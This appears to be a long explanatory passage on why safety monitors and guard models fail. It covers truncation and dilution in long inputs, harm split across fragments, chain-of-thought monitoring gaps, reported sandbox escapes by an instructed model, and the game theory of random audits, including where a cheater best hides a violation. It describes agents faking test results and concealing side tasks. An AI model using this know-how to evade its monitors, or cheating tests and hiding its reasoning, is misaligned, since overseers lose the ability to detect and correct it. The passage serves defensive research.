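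Many spam filters worked this way in the early 2000s. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examined two of them, trained on 490,000 messages from Hotmail users. For each filter, the researchers calculated how many innocent words they would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through. With the best lists, 150 words or fewer were enough, even though the researchers had chosen the words without testing them on the filter. The same list works on many different messages, just as a universal perturbation works on many different images.

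The more accurate filter missed 31% less spam than the other but was not clearly safer. The feature that counted most in a message's favor supplied 63% of the score a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for the other filter. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining made both kinds of filter harder to fool.

In 2019, researchers reported a similar weakness in Cylance's antivirus software, which used a neural network to classify programs. According to CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, adding certain text to a malicious program often made the software classify it as harmless. The researchers reported success with about 85% of the malicious files they tried, and Cylance reported 50% in its own tests. BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, denied that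 this was a "universal bypass", saying it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. But even in Cylance's own tests, one reusable method got half of the malicious files past that component.

Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight. CERT/CC still expected that attackers could manipulate the remaining features enough to evade detection. It based this expectation on experience with neural networks in other fields, not on a test of the repaired product.

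A trained filter can depend on something unrelated to harm. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports a classifier that used only the length of agents' records in a safety benchmark. Its area under the curve (AUROC) was 0.940, nearly as high as that of a classifier that read the full records. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance. When harmful and harmless records had matching lengths, the length-only classifier did no better than chance.

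### Fitting a long text into a short window

Guard models usually have a fixed window, the number of tokens they can read at once. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives 1,024 and 2,048 as common sizes, and Meta's *Prompt Guard* has a window of 512. Developers can truncate a longer text, split it into separate chunks, or scan it in overlapping windows. Meta recommends splitting the text and scanning the segments in parallel.

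It helps if a filter reports what it has not read. Model Armor, a screening service from Google Cloud, has a token limit for each of its filters. If a text is over the limit and the filter finds nothing in it, the filter reports that it skipped the text rather than that it found no match. The customer's software can then hold the text back or send it to another check.

If a guard has a window of 1,024 tokens and cuts off a 10,000-token text to fit, it reads about 10% of the text. Splitting the text into ten separate chunks covers everything, but the guard never reads a passage whole if it crosses a boundary between chunks. For a 200-token passage, this happens about 19% of the time if the position is random and every time in the worst position.

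A sliding window avoids most of these splits. The *stride* is the distance from the start of one window to the start of the next. With a window of *W* tokens, a stride of *S* and a text of *L* tokens, the guard needs

1 + (*L* − *W*) / *S*

windows, with the fraction rounded up. For a stride of 512 that is 1 + 8,976/512, or 19 windows. Wherever a passage begins, some window started at most 511 tokens earlier, so at least 513 tokens of that window remain. Any passage of up to 513 tokens (in general, *W* − *S* + 1) therefore fits inside a single window.

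| Method | Windows needed for 10,000 tokens | Share of the text read | Longest passage certain to fit in one window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 1 | 10% | None |
| Separate chunks | 10 | 100% | 1 token |
| Sliding window, stride 512 | 19 | 100% | 513 tokens |
| Sliding window, stride 256 | 37 | 100% | 769 tokens |

The overlap roughly doubles the number of tokens the filter has to read when the stride is 512, and roughly quadruples it when the stride is 256. A larger window reduces the number of passes. *HaloGuard 1.0* estimates about four passes for the same text with a 4,096-token window and a stride of 2,048, which agrees with the formula.

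### A guard that reads only the opening

In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) measured how truncating text affects a guard called kNNGuard. The guard compares each new input with a bank of 100 labelled examples and judges it by the labels of the most similar ones. It measures similarity using both a language model's activations and a small encoder that turns text into a list of numbers. The encoder reads only the first 256 tokens.

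In one test, the guard had to decide whether a passage supported an answer. Each input contained the passage, then a question, then the answer. The question began beyond the encoder's limit in 61% to 66% of inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, and in all longer inputs. The encoder then receives no part of the answer, so it must give a correct answer and an invented one the same score.

Ronchetti replaced the encoder with one that can read 32,768 tokens, but it still did about as well as chance. The original encoder had also been close to chance on short inputs, which it could read in full. Ronchetti's explanation is that such encodings are too coarse to show whether an answer agrees with a passage. The short window had hidden this second fault, partial reliance, in which a monitor uses only part of the information in what it reads.

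In a test on harmful prompts, such as hate speech and violence, the truncated encoder did fairly well even on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.81 in two set-ups. Harmful content ran throughout these prompts, so the first 256 tokens were about as informative as the middle or the end. This is reassuring about ordinary harmful prompts, but the AUROCs summarize results over many prompts. If all the harm in a prompt comes after token 256, the encoder scores only the harmless opening.

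The other half of the guard, which used activations, read the whole prompt but measured them only at the last token, where a short harmful passage might leave little trace. When it instead measured every 256 tokens and averaged the two most suspicious measurements, its AUROC on long harmful prompts rose from 0.722 to 0.828.

### Why detection falls with length

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models, counting strict and lenient settings separately, on harmful texts placed inside harmless Wikipedia passages of varying length. On average, the share of harmful inputs that the guards caught fell from 76% at a total length of about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000 words. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's share fell only from 84% to 69%, while ShieldGemma's fell from 41% to zero.

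To test whether length alone lowered the guards' detection rate, the researchers also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text. Detection fell only from 85% to 67.5%, so most of the loss in the main test must have come from dilution, the shrinking share of the input that was harmful.

The researchers traced the dilution inside six of the guards. A language model assigns *attention*, weights that determine how much each part of the text contributes to what it computes next. The share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five from the shortest inputs to the longest, and the guards' preference for the verdict "unsafe" over "safe" shrank with it. In inputs of 8,000 words or more, hiding the harmless text from the guards raised detection from 48% to 70%. This failure closely resembles that of the word-score filter, since the guard receives the harmful content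 but the harmless content outweighs it.

Most guards also did better when the harmful text came at the beginning or end of a request than in the middle. In requests of about 16,000 words, the gap averaged 31 percentage points. Chen and colleagues reported average rates for text at a few fixed positions and did not search for the filler or position that would best hide it, so the worst-case rate is probably lower.

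### What splitting restores, and what it costs

Splitting a text into chunks makes any harmful content a larger share of the chunk it is in. Chen and colleagues split long inputs into separate chunks of 64 to 512 words, with the size chosen to suit the guard and the input's length. They flagged the whole input if the guard flagged any chunk. They measured performance with F1, which is high only if a guard catches most harmful inputs and most of its flags are correct. Average F1 across six guards rose from 64.9 to 82.0 out of 100. On the longest inputs it rose from 40.2 to 79.4, close to the 82.7 that the guards scored on the shortest inputs without splitting. Guards that already performed well on long text gained much less.

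However, the change made the guards process about three times as many tokens on the longest inputs. Across all lengths, the share of harmless inputs they wrongly flagged rose from 16.9% to 29.4%.

Each extra window a guard checks adds another chance of a false alarm, because a single flag stops the whole text. Errors add up in the same way under the any-match rule in phones. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows and its mistakes are independent, a text of 19 windows has a 17% chance of a false alarm. In the experiment, the guards flagged 75% of the longest harmless inputs when these were split into 512 chunks of 64 words, and 35% when they were split into 64 chunks of 512 words.

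Ordinary documents might trigger more false alarms, because Chen and colleagues had removed any filler that a set of guards flagged as unsafe. An operator can raise the score at which a piece counts as harmful, but the filter will then miss milder signs of harm.

A remedy that takes less computation is to strengthen the few parts of the guard model that attend most selectively to harmful text. This raised F1 from 64.9 to 76.4, a smaller gain than splitting gave, but false alarms rose only to 21.9%. The method requires access to the guard's internal workings, so customers who use a guard over the internet can't apply it.

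*HaloGuard 1.0* combines the same any-flag rule with overlapping windows, so that all the text is read and any short passage appears whole in at least one window. Because this takes several passes, the developers intend it mainly for checks that run alongside or after the conversation, not for deciding whether to let a request through. The smaller of their two models missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones across seven benchmarks. These scores don't measure how well the overlapping windows work, because prompts in those benchmarks average between 11 and 131 words, by Chen and colleagues' count, and nearly all of them should fit in a single window.

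### Harm that no single piece contains

A guard can read every piece of an output and still miss harm that depends on several pieces together. Suppose a hospital must never reveal who a patient is. One message gives the patient's town, another the date of birth, and a third an unusual job. Each message could describe many people, but together they identify one. A guard that checks the messages separately can correctly judge each one harmless and still miss the leak. Similarly, a classifier that reads a reply without its request can miss harm that appears only when the two are read together.

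*HaloGuard 1.0* suggests that a sliding window also catches a request spread across a long input so that each region looks safe. It can do so only when enough of the request falls inside one window. If every window looks safe, a rule that flags the input when any window is flagged will miss the request.

kNNGuard met the same difficulty without any attacker. Measuring every 256 tokens had improved its detection of harmful prompts, but it made the guard worse at checking answers against long passages, lowering the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.562. The answer came last, so all the earlier measurements came before the guard had read the thing it was supposed to check.

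Harm can also build up over a conversation. When Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on split-up requests, the best ones judged the agent's actions and reached an AUROC of 0.95, but all the monitors were poor at identifying when a run became harmful. The researchers gave credit only if the first flag came after the agent's first harmful commitment and no later than the step that achieved the goal, typically a span of ten messages. Giving a monitor a longer record may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and others (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that simply received more history missed it, and only a monitor that kept a running account of suspicious signs caught it.

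Hu and Wang studied the case in which several agents each produce one piece. In their main experiments, three agents wrote what looked like ordinary fragments of a report, and a final agent joined them into a program that stole login details. The researchers proved a limit on any monitor that sees one fragment at a time:

share of attacks caught − share of harmless traffic flagged ≤ TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between harmless fragments and fragments from an attack. The best a monitor can do is flag exactly those fragments that occur more often in attacks, and TV is the sum of those differences in frequency. If TV is 0.02 and the monitor may flag 5% of harmless fragments, it can catch at most 7% of the harmful ones. This is Xu's ceiling on single-session monitors in another form.

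Splitting an attack into fragments did not by itself defeat the monitors. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents, a trained detector still had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 when the fragments contained visible traces of the attack, but only about 0.50, which is chance level, when each fragment looked harmless. Joining the harmless-looking fragments into one text left the AUROC at about 0.50. A monitor that checked whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into a single object separated attacks from non-attacks perfectly.

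In the researchers' own test environment, monitors that checked one step at a time also did no better than chance. A monitor that checked the joined output reached an average AUROC of 0.874, despite training only on harmless traffic. It looked for signs of program structure, such as the density of code-like words.

Hu and Wang note that this result is narrow. The attacks used three fragments within one task, and the harmful object was always code. On harmful instructions in plain language, the same monitor scored 0.406, worse than chance. When the harmless traffic included real code, it scored 0.090, meaning it ranked the harmless code as more suspicious than the attack about 91% of the time. Although the monitor had access to all the fragments, it relied so heavily on resemblance to code that it behaved much like a keyword filter.

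A monitor with a good AUROC can still fail to stop an attack. The attack succeeded in 58% to 100% of runs across four language models, and monitors that checked single steps made no difference. On one of those models, a monitor that had all the fragments but could not decode them blocked none of 50 attacks. A language model asked to reconstruct the hidden program blocked 6, and a trained detector that read the full record blocked 10. Only a check designed around the attacker's method of encoding the fragments blocked all 50, and a real defender would rarely have that information.

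## Monitors that see the reasoning, the answer or the actions, but not all three

Hu and Wang's single-step monitors failed because each fragment they read looked harmless. Monitors can also miss a whole kind of output. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought and then an answer, and an agent also takes actions, such as running commands or editing files. Many monitors read only one or two of these three.

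Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent instead writes code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. Its answer, "All tests now pass", is true and is what an honest agent would also write. The actions include the code, but a monitor has to work out what the code does to notice the cheat. The chain of thought may contain a sentence such as "I can't fix this, so I'll return the expected values", which almost any monitor could recognise as cheating.

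*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) summarises a UK AISI report that drew on interviews with 25 experts. The report rates the chain of thought as the most informative signal monitors now have, and monitoring actions alone as a minimum. Actions are enough when the harmful act is obviously incriminating, but not when the harm lies in the motive, because an agent that fails a test on purpose may do exactly what a less able agent would do.

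### Why a channel may be missing

Developers often show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the raw text, so an outside monitor may have only the answer and the actions. Reading the reasoning also takes a lot of compute, since it typically runs to thousands of tokens. A monitor that has to stop a model before it acts must judge the reasoning before it is finished.

A model does some of its reasoning within a single *forward pass*, the computation that produces one token, and this reasoning never becomes text. Some experimental models also replace the written steps with a few lists of numbers. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how well monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint, both in these models and in models that reason in words. The monitors' success depended more on the task and on their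 access to the model's internal workings than on whether the reasoning was in words. This is somewhat reassuring for developers, who can read a model's activations, but it doesn't help outsiders, who usually lack that access.

### Why missing evidence needs no passkey

Xu's ceiling on monitors that read a single session applies to a monitor of any channel, and the proof takes a few lines. Let *g* be the share of good runs that a monitor passes and *b* the share of bad runs that it passes. Its balanced accuracy is

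½ × [*g* + (1 − *b*)] = ½ + ½ × (*g* − *b*).

A monitor is a rule that passes or flags each run based on the part it sees. Let *g* be the share of good runs it passes and *b* the share of bad runs it passes. The largest *g* − *b* that any such rule can achieve is, by definition, the total variation distance (TV) between good and bad runs as they appear to the monitor. Balanced accuracy equals ½ + ½ × (*g* − *b*), so it is at most ½ + ½ × TV. Randomizing doesn't raise this limit, because a randomized monitor is a mixture of fixed rules and its *g* − *b* is a weighted average of theirs.

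This is the limit that Hu and Wang proved for single fragments, and it also puts a floor under the pass rate of bad runs:

*b* ≥ *g* − TV.

If a monitor has to pass 99% of good runs and the TV is 0.3, at least 69% of bad runs also pass. If the TV is 0, as it is for a monitor that reads only the answer "All tests now pass", bad runs pass exactly as often as good ones, here 99% of the time. The cheater then doesn't need a passkey, because even the best-chosen bad run could improve on that rate by only one percentage point.

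A high TV gives less protection than it seems to, because it describes only the bad runs that occur now. A model or user who learns what the monitor sees can produce different bad runs whose visible part looks more like good behaviour. Xu's bound therefore shows when a monitor must fail, but it can't show that a monitor is safe.

Giving a monitor another channel never lowers the best performance it could achieve, since it could ignore that channel. A real monitor may or may not do better with the extra evidence.

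### A second run and a rule for comparing

Xu designed the main experiment to test whether monitors fail because evidence is missing or because they use it poorly. To make the TV exactly zero, Xu gave each field, such as a delivery address, four interchangeable values. The software drew two at random, then chose with equal probability which one belonged to the customer. This made clean and leaking sessions look the same on average.

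The table gives the models' average balanced accuracy with different evidence, with and without an explicit rule for comparing it.

| What the monitor has | No comparison rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 50.5% | 50.4% (it imagines a second run) |
| A real second run, with the other customer's data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

Neither the evidence nor the rule was enough alone. One model was given the true value and still scored 49%. The imagined run failed because the models guessed the second value correctly only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible values. In 62% of cases they repeated the value they had been shown, found no difference and approved the session. When they did invent a different value, they blocked the session only 15% of the time, although the rule required them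 to block it every time.

On undecidable cases, Xu let the models answer that the session alone could not settle the matter, which would have been an honest reply. The models gave that answer 12.6% of the time.

At the other extreme, where the leaked value was plainly the wrong kind for its field, the models averaged 60.9%, and most of the shortfall came from poor use of evidence. Telling them to check for such mismatches closed 61% of the gap. Xu doesn't explain the remaining 16 points, which might be due to limited ability. The models were also old by late 2026 (the strongest were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4), so newer ones may use more of the evidence they see, though their ceiling would be the same.

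A monitor that runs a request twice and compares the replies has to decide which differences matter, because a model rarely words a reply the same way twice. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested field, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that field and wrongly flagged 0.9% of clean sessions, but caught only 1.4% of leaks in a passing remark elsewhere in the reply. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of those other leaks but flagged 75.7% of clean sessions. Anyone who can steer a leak into a passing remark can therefore get it past the narrower comparison 98.6% of the time, even though the monitor has received both replies in full.

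The remedy also varied with what was monitored. Xu repeated the test on flattery, where a model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses. A single conversation can't show this if the user is right, and monitors that saw only one scored about 50%. They averaged 83.9% when they were also given a second run, in which the user took the opposite view, and a rule for comparing the two. But the results ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%).

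### What the answer leaves out

The most common monitor in practice checks only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much such a monitor misses. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion, the model's own earlier answer, or an answer from leaked material. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

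| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

When the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned it was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B but 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained any of the words, although 93% of its chains of thought did.

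The size of the gap depends on a crude test for words from a list. Young's lists include ordinary terms such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", and a chain of thought of several thousand tokens is more likely than a short answer to contain one by accident. The result for leaked material is more reliable, because words such as "stolen" and "unauthorized" seldom turn up by chance in a science question. In 62.7% of those cases, the words appeared only in the reasoning. Models were much more open about following a professor, which they mentioned in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time.

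This word search would catch 33% of these cases from the answer alone and 88% from both texts. If it never raised a false alarm, its balanced accuracy would be 66% and 94% respectively. The real figures would be lower, because a model can mention a hint and still reject it, which would trigger a false alarm.

Similarly, a monitor that can check only conclusions passes every flawed argument with a correct conclusion, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out.

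Reading the reasoning as well as the answer can make a monitor miss violations, though. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), a small monitor judged whether a model's answers complied with a written constitution. In some cases, it correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the answer but changed its verdict when it also read the model's reasoning, which contained a plausible excuse. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled in this way on at most two of 60 examples. But running the larger monitor on everything would cost too much, and if a cheaper monitor screens cases first and is misled by the excuse, it is unlikely to pass the case on.

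### Cutting the reasoning short

A monitor that reads only part of a chain of thought does best if it reads the part that decided the answer, which can be hard to find. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step, they used the model's activations to estimate how much probability it already gave to the correct answer. They counted the model as settled on that answer once that probability passed 30%, then checked whether the text had stated the answer yet.

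The two signals agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal had already stopped changing while the text still read as if the model were deliberating.

To find out whether this later text affected the answer, Li and colleagues cut the reasoning off and let the model answer from what remained. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut at one of these idle steps than when they cut at a random step. In another test, replacing the text of idle steps with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. These steps therefore seem to have contributed little to the answer. They still look like ordinary reasoning, since three language models that read only the text mislabelled most of them. The nine models tested were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the 30% threshold shows when a model settled but not why.

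A monitor that reads only the end of a chain of thought may therefore be reading text written after the model decided. Young cites supporting work by Ye and others (2026), which found that the last 15% to 30% of a chain of thought had a diminishing influence on the answer. A monitor that reads only the beginning may miss an answer that the model has settled on but not written down.

Several experiments have tested monitors that see only the beginning of the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a monitor read the first steps of a chain of thought and either named the answer the model had settled on or replied that it could not yet tell. The researchers also stopped the model at the same points and made it answer immediately. Li and colleagues describe the results as showing that models can settle on an answer before the text reveals it, especially on easier problems.

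*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) measured monitors' balanced accuracy at fixed points along the reasoning to find when evidence relevant to safety becomes available. A probe on the model's activations was the most accurate when results were pooled over all points. Training the model to reason more openly raised the text monitors' accuracy close to what the probe had reached before that training.

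The contrast was starker in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tested whether monitors could tell that an agent was about to reveal a secret. Two text monitors scored the agent's reasoning up to each of five evenly spaced points and then up to the end, and the highest score counted for each case. The researchers blanked out the text from the point where the secret appeared, so that the monitors could not just spot it. One monitor, Jev, had an area under the curve of 0.60. The other, GPT-5-nano, scored 0.36, meaning it usually rated leaks as less suspicious than harmless cases. A probe working from the same reasoning scored 0.93. The evidence appeared early enough to use, so the main fault of these two monitors was partial reliance.

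How much of the reasoning a monitor needs probably depends on what it looks for. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) computed a measure of successful reasoning from the activations for the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the tokens. The measure performed better as more tokens were included, and at 75% it usually performed about as well as it did with all of them.

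No published study seems to have tested monitors that receive only the last part of a chain of thought, and no one seems to have looked for a single text that passes many monitors, each reading a different part. The claim that truncated reasoning creates universal passkeys therefore rests on analogy, mainly with filters that read only the start of a long document. The analogy works well for a monitor that always reads only the same opening section. Text with a harmless opening would pass that monitor whatever followed, just as a log passes a monitor that reads only its first three steps if the bad step comes later.

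It is weaker in one respect, because an attacker can write a document in any order, but a model that needs its written reasoning to solve a problem can't always postpone or omit the incriminating part.

### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Many researchers are hopeful about monitoring the chain of thought because they think that if a task is too hard to do in a forward pass or two, the model has to work it out in text, where a monitor can read it. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that the opportunity might be fragile.

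Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a gap in this argument. A model may need written reasoning for the task but not for the thing the monitor looks for. In their example, a model diagnosing a patient has to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but the patient's age can affect the diagnosis without appearing in its reasoning.

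The test used difficult diagnoses that a model gave less than 1% of the time when it had to answer without reasoning. If the model gives the right diagnosis in 50% of attempts when the prompt includes the patient's sex, and in 40% when it doesn't, then at least (50 − 40)/50, or 20%, of the correct answers depended on that detail. By this method, sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either as an influence.

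The tasks were harmless, and nobody had trained the models to hide anything. The finding matters most for biases and motives, which can influence a decision without requiring any reasoning steps of their own. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work for plans that require many consecutive reasoning steps, but they did not test this.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically. Let *I* be the *mutual information* between the chain of thought and the property being monitored, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about that property for someone who already knows the prompt. They proved that reading the reasoning can raise the accuracy of an ideal monitor by at most

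√(2 × *I*).

If *I* is 0, the reasoning is useless to any monitor. If it is 0.02 (in natural units, where one fair coin toss is about 0.69), the gain is at most 20 percentage points. Above 0.5, the formula's limit is over 100 points, so it doesn't constrain the gain. A chain of thought that the model needs for its answer must carry some information about that answer, but it may carry none about the property the monitor checks for.

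Anwar and colleagues describe two ways real monitors fall short of the ideal. A monitor can misread what the reasoning implies about the model's output, or it can predict the output correctly but misjudge whether it is bad. The researchers expect the second problem to cause more errors for current models. Using a copy of the model as its own monitor would remove the first problem, since the copy would interpret the reasoning as the model does, but not the second.

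### Longer runs

The guard models that screened long documents did worse as the texts grew, because harmless filler outweighed the harmful passage. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, found the opposite pattern when they gave agents a hidden side task alongside their main one and had a monitor read the reasoning. Agents that needed many steps to finish the side task were easier to catch than those that needed only a few. Side tasks that required written reasoning were also easier to detect.

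The extra length probably came from work on the hidden task, so longer text also contained more evidence of it. However, the comparison counts only runs in which the side task succeeded, and tasks that take many steps may differ from short ones in other ways.

In the same experiments, Yong and colleagues trained a model to write its mathematical reasoning in different styles, using no examples of hiding anything. They scored monitoring by multiplying the share of side tasks the monitor caught by the share of innocent runs it passed. The score fell from 0.94 to 0.68 after this training, and it fell much further when they told the model to conceal the side task. Asking the model to be open recovered much of the loss, which helps developers whose models follow such requests.

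Longer sessions don't help monitors when the evidence is missing altogether. When Xu extended sessions from two turns to 64 while keeping the TV at zero, monitors that saw a single run stayed within half a point of 50%. With a second run and the comparison rule, five of seven models held steady or improved as sessions grew. The other two lost up to 39 points, a drop that their scores on short sessions did not predict.

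### The evidence in late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining improves the reasoning that models do without writing it down, and that later stages of training can increase their control over what they do write. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, although they measured these two abilities and not monitoring itself.

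UK AISI's pre-release tests of new models support that expectation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

One of these properties is the need to write things down. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without written working, according to an account of the tests by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being asked.

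UK AISI also told models to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

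These results are averages for models acting under instruction against one kind of monitor. A rate of 45% could come from many methods that each work occasionally, or from one method that works nearly every time, which would be a universal passkey.

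## Auditing a random sample of actions

Even a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning, answers and actions may have time to check only some of them. A common compromise is to pick a small share of the actions at random and examine those thoroughly. This share is the *audit rate*, written here as ε. The auditor learns nothing about the actions it skips, but nobody can predict which actions those will be.

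### The chance that every violation escapes

Suppose that the auditor checks each action with probability ε, independently of the others, and recognises every violation it checks. One violation then escapes with probability 1 − ε, and the chance that *k* violations all escape is

(1 − ε)ᵏ.

A monitor that audits a random 5% of actions has a 95% chance of missing a single violation, but only about a 5% chance of missing every one of 59 violations.

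| Audit rate | Chance that one violation escapes | Violations before the auditor has a 50% chance of catching any | Violations before it has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 139 | 598 |
| 1% | 99% | 69 | 299 |
| 5% | 95% | 14 | 59 |
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 14 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 5 |

For low audit rates, the last column is about 3/ε. Sampling therefore suits faults that recur. If a coding agent fakes its test results in 1% of 10,000 tasks, an auditor who checks 5% of the tasks has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one fake. But if an agent deletes a company's backups once, the same auditor will probably miss it. To catch a single act 95% of the time, the auditor would have to check 95% of all actions before they took effect.

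The formula also depends on what the auditor picks. If it picks whole sessions at a rate of 5%, and all 59 violations are in one session, they all escape 95% of the time. The auditor may also miss a violation it checks. If it recognises one with probability *d*, the chance that all *k* escape becomes (1 − ε × *d*)ᵏ. If *d* is 50%, all 59 violations escape about 22% of the time instead of 5%, and if *d* is zero, they always escape, whatever the audit rate.

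### Inspection games

A cheater can choose when to break a rule, and will look for actions that the auditor is less likely to pick. An *inspection game* is a mathematical model of this contest, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, keeps an obligation it may gain by breaking.

The study of inspection games grew out of arms control. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates its first phase to 1961–1968, when researchers studied how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. In 1962 Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed an inspector who has to spread a few visits over a larger number of periods. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, researchers turned to accounting for nuclear material, where the inspector must also allow for measurement errors. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir,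 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. It treats inspection as an extension of ordinary statistical testing to cases where the inspected party can manipulate the data.

The simplest case needs only a few lines of algebra. An agent takes *N* actions, exactly one of which is a violation, and the auditor can check *n* of them. Let *q*ᵢ be the probability that the auditor checks action *i*. These probabilities add up to *n*, so their average is *n*/*N*, and at least one action must have a probability of *n*/*N* or less. A cheater who knows the auditor's rule, but not the draw, can put the violation there. It then passes with a probability of at least

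1 − *n*/*N*.

If a monitor audits *n* of *N* actions, no selection rule can guarantee more than an *n*/*N* chance of catching a violation. A uniform random choice reaches this limit because it gives every action the same chance of being audited. With 50 audits over 1,000 actions, a violation passes 95% of the time wherever the cheater puts it. Checking every twentieth action takes the same amount of work but lets a well-placed violation pass every time.

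### The minimax theorem

The cheater can also randomize, by putting the violation in a uniformly random place. The violation then passes with probability 1 − *n*/*N* against any rule with *n* audits, even one the cheater doesn't know. Since the auditor can guarantee a pass rate no higher than this, and the cheater can guarantee one no lower, neither can improve on it.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a balance exists in every two-player game with finitely many options in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For audits, his *minimax theorem* takes this form:

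minimum over audit rules of [the maximum pass rate over placements] = maximum over mixtures of placements of [the minimum pass rate over audit rules]

When both the auditor and the party placing violations can randomise, the worst-case pass rate under the best audit rule equals the average pass rate over the mixture of placements that is hardest for the auditor. In the simple game that mixture is uniform, so the worst-case pass rate is no higher than the average for violations in random places. This is why the ten-step log had no passkey once the monitor picked its steps at random. Master prints and universal perturbations depend on a large gap between the worst-case and average pass rates. Here the gap is zero, but at an audit rate of 5% both rates are still 95%.

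The theorem also helps a designer who faces many kinds of cheating. Suppose that for every mixture of known tricks, some available audit has at least a 30% chance of catching the cheater. Then a single random mixture of audits has at least a 30% chance of catching each trick, even if the cheater knows the mixture. The designer still has to know the tricks, and no mixture can catch a trick that fools every available audit.

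### What the cheater learns from earlier audits

In Dresher's game, the inspectee can count the inspector's visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version in which the inspectee may plan several violations with different rewards.

Counting the audits doesn't help a cheater if a caught violation merely fails and brings no further penalty. Suppose an auditor will check five of 100 actions at random, and the cheater waits until after the fifth audit to act, when no checks remain. This works unless the hundredth action is one of the five, so the cheater succeeds 95% of the time, the same as without counting.

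Seeing the inspections does help an inspectee when being caught carries a penalty. In a game with two periods, one inspection, and a penalty as large as the reward for cheating, an inspectee who can't see the inspections gains nothing on average by cheating, because the inspector can choose either period with equal probability. An inspectee who can see them can wait, then cheat in the second period only if the inspection has already happened. By von Stengel's formula, this option is worth a third of the reward on average, and the inspector's best response is to visit in the first period only a third of the time. An auditor of AI agents can avoid this loss by drawing the sample after the work is complete or by hiding earlier picks from the agent.

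An auditor usually doesn't know how many violations it has already missed. Von Stengel proves that the inspector in this game doesn't need to know, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. The best probability of inspecting then depends only on how many periods and inspections remain.

### Who makes the draw, and from what

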